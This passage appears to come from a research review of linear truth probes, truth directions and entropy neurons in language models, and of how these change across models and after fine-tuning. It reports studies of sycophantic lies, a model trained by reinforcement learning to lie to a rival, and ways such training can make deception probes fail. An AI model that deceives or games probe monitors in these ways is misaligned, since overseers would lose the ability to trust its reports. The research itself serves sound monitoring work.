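Before the normalisation, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones. A linear score at that point is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the attribute, so the scores of "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those of "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". The two true pairs therefore can't both score above a threshold while the two false ones score below it.

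The network also uses the difference to adjust its confidence. At the second subject, the hidden state is shorter after a true pair, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number, which produces larger logits and a sharper prediction. Entropy neurons change confidence through the same division.

### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a version in which every weight could change, with 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts. It gave the right second attribute a probability close to 1 even in false sequences, where that was a bad prediction. A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches (roughly a million examples), and the change was abrupt. At about the same time, the network became less confident after false pairs. One would expect this order, since a network can't detect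 a mismatch until it has learned what should match.

When 99.9% of the sequences were true, the truth signal appeared later. When all of them were true, it never appeared, except in the simplified version with fixed attention. This is probably because a network with trainable attention learns to ignore the first pair when that pair is always true.

Small transformers with MLPs, trained on ordinary sentences from CounterFact, went through the same two phases. Here too, the researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false sentences with false ones. Each network learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show whether one direction would work for several kinds of fact.

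### Signs of it in pretrained models

In Llama-3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues placed true or false sentences before a statement about the language a person speaks. The probability the model gave the right language was about 4.5 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the right answer's probability, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, although part of the gap may come from true sentences raising the probability rather than false ones lowering it.

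The study also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using saved copies of the model. Each input contained either true or false statements, followed by a final factual statement. The probe had to detect whether the earlier statements were true or false. The entropy gap measures how much less certain the model was after false statements than after true ones.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Entropy gap |
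|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The two phases overlap much more than in the small network. By step 3,000 the model completed only a quarter of the facts but was already less certain after false context. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because a real model keeps meeting new facts throughout training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The results therefore give more support to their explanation of why models track truth than to the specific mechanism they propose.

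The small network's world also leaves out much of what makes it hard to tell true from false. It has only one relation, so each subject has one true attribute, while a real country has both a capital and a currency. Its facts have no logical links, such as the one between a street being in Paris and being in France. Its false attributes are random, but real falsehoods are often plausible and widely repeated. The attribute that most often follows a subject is treated as true, so a popular misconception would count as true. This setup therefore can't explain why probes separate misconceptions from correct answers on TruthfulQA. A richer version might, if misconceptions tend to appear alongside other false claims.

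### Similar structure in different models

If tracking truth helps a model predict text, models trained on similar text should develop similar signals. Two models could have the same kind of structure even if a direction from one is useless in the other.

Bao and colleagues tested whether the structure comes from training. Probes for the truth of statements about animals had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B with its trained weights, and 0.50 to 0.58 with random weights.

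Training produces more consistent truth directions in some models than in others. Probes trained on affirmative statements generalized better to negated ones in more capable models. They succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, linear probes and small neural networks performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues conclude that failures on negation come from the model rather than the probe.

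The choice of layer may explain part of this pattern. The scores come from layer 12 or 13 in every model except the 70-billion-parameter ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-dependent direction was still as strong as the general one at layer 12 and weakened afterwards, so a later layer might have given the smaller models better scores. More capable models may reach a general direction earlier relative to their depth. The models are also all Llamas, and they differ in size and training data as well as capability.

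Adarsh and colleagues report that context also affects large and small models differently. When a statement follows relevant rather than irrelevant context, larger models mainly change the direction that separates true from false, while smaller models mainly change how far apart their representations of true and false statements are.

Vicidomini found more agreement among 14 models of about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, drawn from six families. Truth was most readable at a layer between 36% and 63% of the way through each model. At that layer, truth was easier to read from what attention added to the residual stream than from what the MLP added in all 14 models, although the AUROC advantage ranged from 0.006 to 0.137. The next few MLPs made truth harder to read, and switching them off raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.21 in all nine models tested.

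Vicidomini also computed a truth direction for each category of fact and measured the cosine between each pair of directions. These cosines can be compared across models without translating one model's hidden states into another's. For example, if two models share the same structure and the directions for capitals and languages are close in one, they should be close in the other. The cosines agreed to some extent in all 91 pairs of models, with an average agreement of 0.798 after correcting for measurement noise. Shared ancestry doesn't seem to explain this, because agreement with the rest of the models was higher for two models trained from scratch than for models trained to imitate a larger one.

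The models all processed the same sentences, though, so some of the agreement between them may reflect which categories use similar wording. As a control, Vicidomini checked the embedding layer, before any processing, and found no such arrangement. But the hidden states are taken from the final full stop, which is the same in every sentence, so the embeddings there couldn't have differed. A better control would give different models differently worded sentences.

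### Moving a direction to another model

Cho and colleagues found that the correctness signal has a similar form in all 11 of their models, with a probe needing only a few directions. But the probes didn't transfer between models. A probe trained on GPT-2 had an AUROC of 0.59 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium under the same conditions. A probe trained on GPT-2 Medium scored 0.50 on GPT-2, and transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave scores of 0.44 to 0.48.

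These scores are weak evidence about whether the models represent correctness in the same way, because the numbering of a hidden state's entries is arbitrary. If one model records truth in entry 5 and another in entry 700, a probe that uses entry 5 will fail on the second model even if everything else is identical. A fair test requires first learning how the two models' hidden states correspond.

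Sadeghi and Becker did this for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran 12,800 neutral texts through each pair of models and fitted a linear map from the hidden states of model A to those of model B,

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b .$$

To move a steering direction $v$ from A to B, they used $Mv$. A probe needs a map $M'$ in the opposite direction. It estimates A's hidden state from B's and then applies A's weights $w_A$:

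$$w_A^\top(M'h_B+b') = (M'^\top w_A)^\top h_B + \text{constant}.$$

The vector $M'^\top w_A$ is the transferred probe. The texts used for fitting had no truth labels, so the fitting couldn't favour directions that detect truth.

For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, which implies roughly 0.9 for the transferred ones. Transferred steering directions had 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons. AUROC exaggerates this gap between probes and steering because scores near 1 leave little room to differ. On a scale without that ceiling, probes kept 65 to 79%, which was a larger share than steering kept in 9 comparisons, including all six for truthfulness. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment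 texts less well than neutral text, which may have weakened steering.

This supports shared structure much more strongly than the raw transfer tests count against it. But the truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, and a map between whole hidden states would carry over a signal for the style of that benchmark's answers just as well as a signal for truth. Training the probe on one dataset in model A and testing it on a different dataset in model B would help separate the two signals.

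Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes between models, this time ones that predict whether any of a model's six answers to a trivia question will be right. These probes kept 89 to 96% of their above-chance performance. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, so the probes probably transferred in part because they detect questions that are hard for all three.

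Other researchers have moved steering directions for properties unrelated to truth between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted the map using only the models' unembedding matrices, and most of the transferred directions worked about as well as the originals. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that make a model reply in another language and moved them between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The results varied more, with some languages transferring almost completely and others hardly at all. Transferring one concept successfully therefore doesn't guarantee that another will transfer, even between models in the same family.

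### Neurons that recur

Individual neurons are much less consistent than directions. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each other model whose activation correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the best correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5.

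Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small. Many of the universal neurons respond to something simple, such as a particular word, a comma just before the current token, or medical text. Since these runs shared their architecture and training data, matches between unrelated models are probably even rarer.

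Neurons' roles recur across models more reliably than individual neurons do. In all five runs of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become more common after the middle of the network. Near the end, neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated entropy neurons in one run of GPT-2 Medium and one of GPT-2 Small. In each, the entropy neuron had a counterpart that writes in nearly the opposite direction. Stolfo and colleagues later found entropy neurons in several model families, so this role recurs too, but the neurons may not activate on the same text in each model.

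### Larger models

Most of the open models in this research have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and most of the larger ones are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Truth directions were most consistent at 70 billion parameters in tests by Bao and colleagues and by Marks and Tegmark, but a model of that size also had the probe scores that fell fastest on Haller and colleagues' unusual wording. Greater consistency across negation may not bring greater robustness to new wording, so it isn't safe to assume that even larger models will improve on both. Outside researchers can run these tests on larger models with public weights, but only a closed model's developers can access its hidden states.

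## Does fine-tuning change these directions and neurons?

Sadeghi and Becker had to fit a map between unrelated models before a direction from one would work in another. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a direction from the original model might work in the fine-tuned one without a map.

Researchers can test whether fine-tuning changes a truth direction in three ways. They can measure the angle between the old direction and a newly fitted one, apply the old probe to the fine-tuned model, or steer that model with the old direction. These tests can give different results. Suppose fine-tuning moves every hidden state the same distance along the truth direction. The angle and the old probe's AUROC stay the same, but the probe's threshold is now in the wrong place, so its accuracy may fall to 50%. If later layers stop responding to the direction, the old probe still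 works but steering fails. If the direction changes only along dimensions in which hidden states hardly vary, the angle changes but the old probe works about as well as before. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model is a weaker test because it shows only that the information is still readable.

### Simple statements

Du, Li and colleagues ran all three tests in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025). They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. They also compared the base and Instruct versions of Mistral-7B. They computed each model's truth direction as a difference of means, and the directions from the three Llama models had high cosine similarity.

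For the other two tests, they trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. They scored steering by how far it moved the average $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$, as a fraction of the distance to the opposite extreme. If false statements average −0.6 and steering raises them to 0.8, they have moved 1.4 of the 1.6 to the maximum of 1, so the effect is 0.88. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

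| Test statements | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Element symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
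| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe did better than the Instruct model's own probe on three of the six sets, and its direction steered better on five. Results for Mistral were similar. On the city statements, the base model's probe was only 81.1% accurate in the base model itself. Post-training therefore either moved true and false statements further apart along the base model's direction or positioned them better relative to the threshold.

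The stable direction may not represent truth in general. The test statements are almost all affirmative, and the Llama directions come from layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity-dependent direction to be as strong as the general truth direction. Repeating the transfer tests on negated statements would show whether post-training preserves both directions.

Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If so, a probe trained on the base model could still work after post-training but miss the new representations.

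Refusal gave a different result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction only reduced it to 95%. Results for Gemma-2-9B were similar. But in a small Qwen model, removing the base model's direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, so refusal directions don't always change this much. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and its "refusal direction" may mostly separate harmful text from harmless text. The contrast with truth is plausible because post-training teaches models to refuse, while a base model may already need to track truth to predict text.

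In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the signal stays in the same attention heads after fine-tuning. They trained a probe on each head to separate answers that fit a supplied text or image from answers that don't, and used the probe's accuracy as the head's score. The scores of language models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those of versions that also process images. For Vicuna-7B and its descendants, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.64 even when the two models' probes used different datasets. Amplifying the best heads in a descendant reduced its errors about as much using the original model's scores as using the descendant's own. This is evidence that the signal stays in the same heads, but it doesn't show that the signal keeps the same direction, because each model had its own probes.

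### Answers that please the user

Ying and colleagues found that post-training had a larger effect on the detection of sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its original answer for one the user prefers. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B.

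This is compatible with Du and colleagues' results. Ying and colleagues tested whether sycophantic lies differ from honest answers in the same way that false statements differ from true ones. That relationship can change even if the truth direction doesn't. They trained a new probe for each model, so they didn't test whether an old one still worked.

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Suppose also that the truth direction is $(1, 0)$ in both the base and the chat model. The table gives the average difference between honest and sycophantic answers, and the AUROC of two probes.

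| Model | Honest minus sycophantic | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $(0.9, 3)$ | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Chat | $(0.4, 3)$ | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The probe trained on facts is the same in both models and would transfer perfectly on simple statements. It detects sycophancy less well only because the two kinds of answer now differ less along its direction.

In the Qwen models, the effect of post-training appeared only when Ying and colleagues regularised the probes more strongly, so it depends partly on how they fitted the probes. They suggest that the change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they didn't test this with an intervention. Training that rewards agreement may instead make models switch answers more often and also change what their hidden states contain when they do. Even in the base models, an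 AUROC of 0.74 is too low for a dependable detector.

### Old probes after narrower training

Besides broad post-training, developers fine-tune models for narrow purposes. Few studies have checked whether a truth probe fitted before such fine-tuning still works afterwards. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about an alternative reality, a method for giving a model chosen beliefs or behaviours. They used truth probes fitted to the unmodified model to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over four versions of each model with different hidden behaviours.

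| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned directly | Change learned on the base model, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the base model and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model. They designed this method, which they call grafting, to do less damage to unrelated beliefs.

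Despite the drop in Qwen, the probe may still detect what the model represents as true. After direct fine-tuning, the model gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. If its hidden states changed in the same way, a probe that detects what the model represents as true should separate real from fictional things less well.

Llama's answers changed greatly too. The gap between the probabilities it gave for real and fictional things existing fell from 78 to 23 percentage points. The old probe's AUROC hardly changed, so a researcher who monitored only that would have missed most of the change. AUROC depends only on order, and real things could still have ranked above fictional ones even if their probe scores had moved much closer together.

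Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, can make a truth probe appear to fail completely. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for reporting a secret value of 0 or 1 truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The trained model lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while a probe trained on both had one of 1.000.

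The first probe fails for much the same reason as a probe trained only on affirmative sentences. With the ally, the true value and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe can learn either. With the rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that learned the rewarded answer ranks every case backwards. An AUROC near 0 therefore doesn't show that training removed the truth from the hidden states. The prompt stated the secret value, though, so the successful probe may only have detected a copy of it.

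Both of these probes were newly fitted. In a separate test, Jayabahu compared new and unchanged probes by varying the prompt of Llama-3.1-8B without changing its weights. Probes refitted for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with the rival, while a single probe fitted under another prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Refitting can therefore make the model appear to have changed when much of the change is in the probe.

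Jayabahu also cites 2026 work by Taufeeque and colleagues on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Across four models, the average AUROC of probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376, although the reinforcement learning never targeted the probes. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261.

New probes can also do better after fine-tuning. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, a 2026 study of five models, reports that the best AUROC for separating honest from dishonest conditions rose by 0.16 to 0.28 after fine-tuning on wrong answers. According to the study, the probes may have detected traces of the fine-tuning itself.

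Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, could also change these directions and neurons. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, found that models with 4-bit and even 2-bit weights still represent true and false statements differently internally. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe accuracies of at least 80% on ordinary-language benchmarks. These results show that probes can read the signal after quantisation, but a probe fitted to the full-precision model might need a new direction or threshold. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) measured how far quantisation moves hidden states in general. Its main measure showed a shift of 2.1% with 8-bit weights and 6.2% with 4-bit weights, so a probe fitted before quantisation is probably more reliable at 8 bits than at 4.

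### The same entropy neurons

Post-trained models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. Entropy neurons adjust confidence by rescaling the logits, so changes in these neurons could contribute to this. To identify them in each model, Du and colleagues took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. They then counted how many neurons appeared in both the base and post-trained models' lists.

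| Base model | Shared with the Instruct version | Shared with the supervised version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 of 10 | not tested |

Each list comes from thousands of candidates, so two random lists would almost never share even one neuron. The weights of the shared neurons also hardly changed. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

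The comparison rules out the explanation that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons. But it uses only the neurons' output weights. Post-training may have changed their input weights or the hidden states that reach them, so the same ten neurons could raise entropy less in the Instruct model. Baroni and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Medium, where ordinary fine-tuning weakened the effect of ablating entropy neurons.

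Du and colleagues' selection method may also miss some relevant neurons. Tighidet and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B the neurons that best fit the other criteria had smaller weights than average, and the first step of Du and colleagues' method excludes such neurons. A more direct test would be to ablate the same neurons in the base and post-trained models on the same text and compare the changes in entropy.

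### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Developers can also fine-tune a model specifically to estimate its confidence. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did this with ten open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability that its original version gave to the right option. They then tested it on categories of questions left out of training.

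Before fine-tuning, the models' stated numerical confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After fine-tuning, the confidence estimated by a linear probe, trained together with the model, had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this improvement could come from the probe alone, because Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had already found that a probe on an unmodified model often predicts success much better than the model's stated confidence does. Testing a probe on the unmodified models would show how much of it does. The fine-tuned models also lost the ability to answer the questions, so each became a separate predictor of the original model's accuracy.

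Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions were based on. They compared accuracy with output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few of the $M$ options:

$$\mathrm{Con} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}.$$

Consistency and accuracy differ most when a model is confident in a wrong answer. For example, if a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra and two other options 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is 0.01.

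When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its predictions correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), while on arithmetic they correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions were much closer to their training questions than the medical test questions were to theirs. Models trained on arithmetic switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine. Across all the test questions, predictions tracked accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as distance from the training data grew.

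One would expect this from a predictor that has no information about whether the model's most frequent answer is right. Such a predictor minimises its squared error by predicting the average accuracy on all questions with similar consistency. That average is high when consistency is high, because a competent model is usually right when it answers consistently, and it is 25% when the model picks at random among four options. As expected, the Qwen model's predicted accuracy on medical questions never fell below 25%, even where its actual accuracy was close to zero.

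On questions similar to the training data, a model can instead learn which kinds of question it gets wrong. Yax and colleagues compare the model to an outside observer who has watched it answer similar questions. Consistency tracking appeared early in training and accuracy tracking later. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

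After fine-tuning, the model's confidence on unfamiliar subjects remains high for errors it makes consistently. Cheang and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes, which were poor at detecting errors that come from strong associations. Fine-tuning on more subjects might extend the range of subjects on which confidence tracks accuracy, but these experiments give little reason to expect the improvement to generalise beyond the subjects used in training.

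### Confidence scores after ordinary fine-tuning

Many systems use confidence scores that need no training, such as the average probability of an answer's tokens or the variation among repeated answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 such scores on six models before and after supervised fine-tuning for translation, question answering or school mathematics. It measured how well each score ranks answers by quality, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

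Of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, 112 got worse (43 of them statistically significantly) and 104 got better (47 significantly). The study concludes that nobody can predict whether a combination will get better or worse.

The even split may be partly an artefact of how the study scored entropy. When a model becomes more confident in an answer, token probability rises and entropy falls, so researchers have to reverse the sign of entropy before using it as a confidence score. The study may not have done this, because in all 18 combinations of model and task, the reported changes for the two scores have opposite signs and usually almost the same size, such as +0.626 and −0.638. Token probability alone improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were in mathematics, so the direction of change may be more predictable than the even split suggests.

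Some of the change also comes from the models learning to do the task at all, because their outputs before fine-tuning often weren't real attempts at it. Between the end of the first pass through the training data and the end of training, only two of the 110 declines were significant.

The evidence for overconfidence uses token probabilities, so it avoids the sign problem. For Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, continued training raised the probability of 51% of answers while their quality fell, and did the opposite for only 12%. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for outputs that resembled the training data. In a further test on TruthfulQA, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of token probability for detecting correct answers from 0.69 to 0.55 in Qwen2.5-14B but raised it from 0.40 to 0.52 in Gemma-2-9B. Anyone who uses such a score therefore has to retest it on the fine-tuned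 model.
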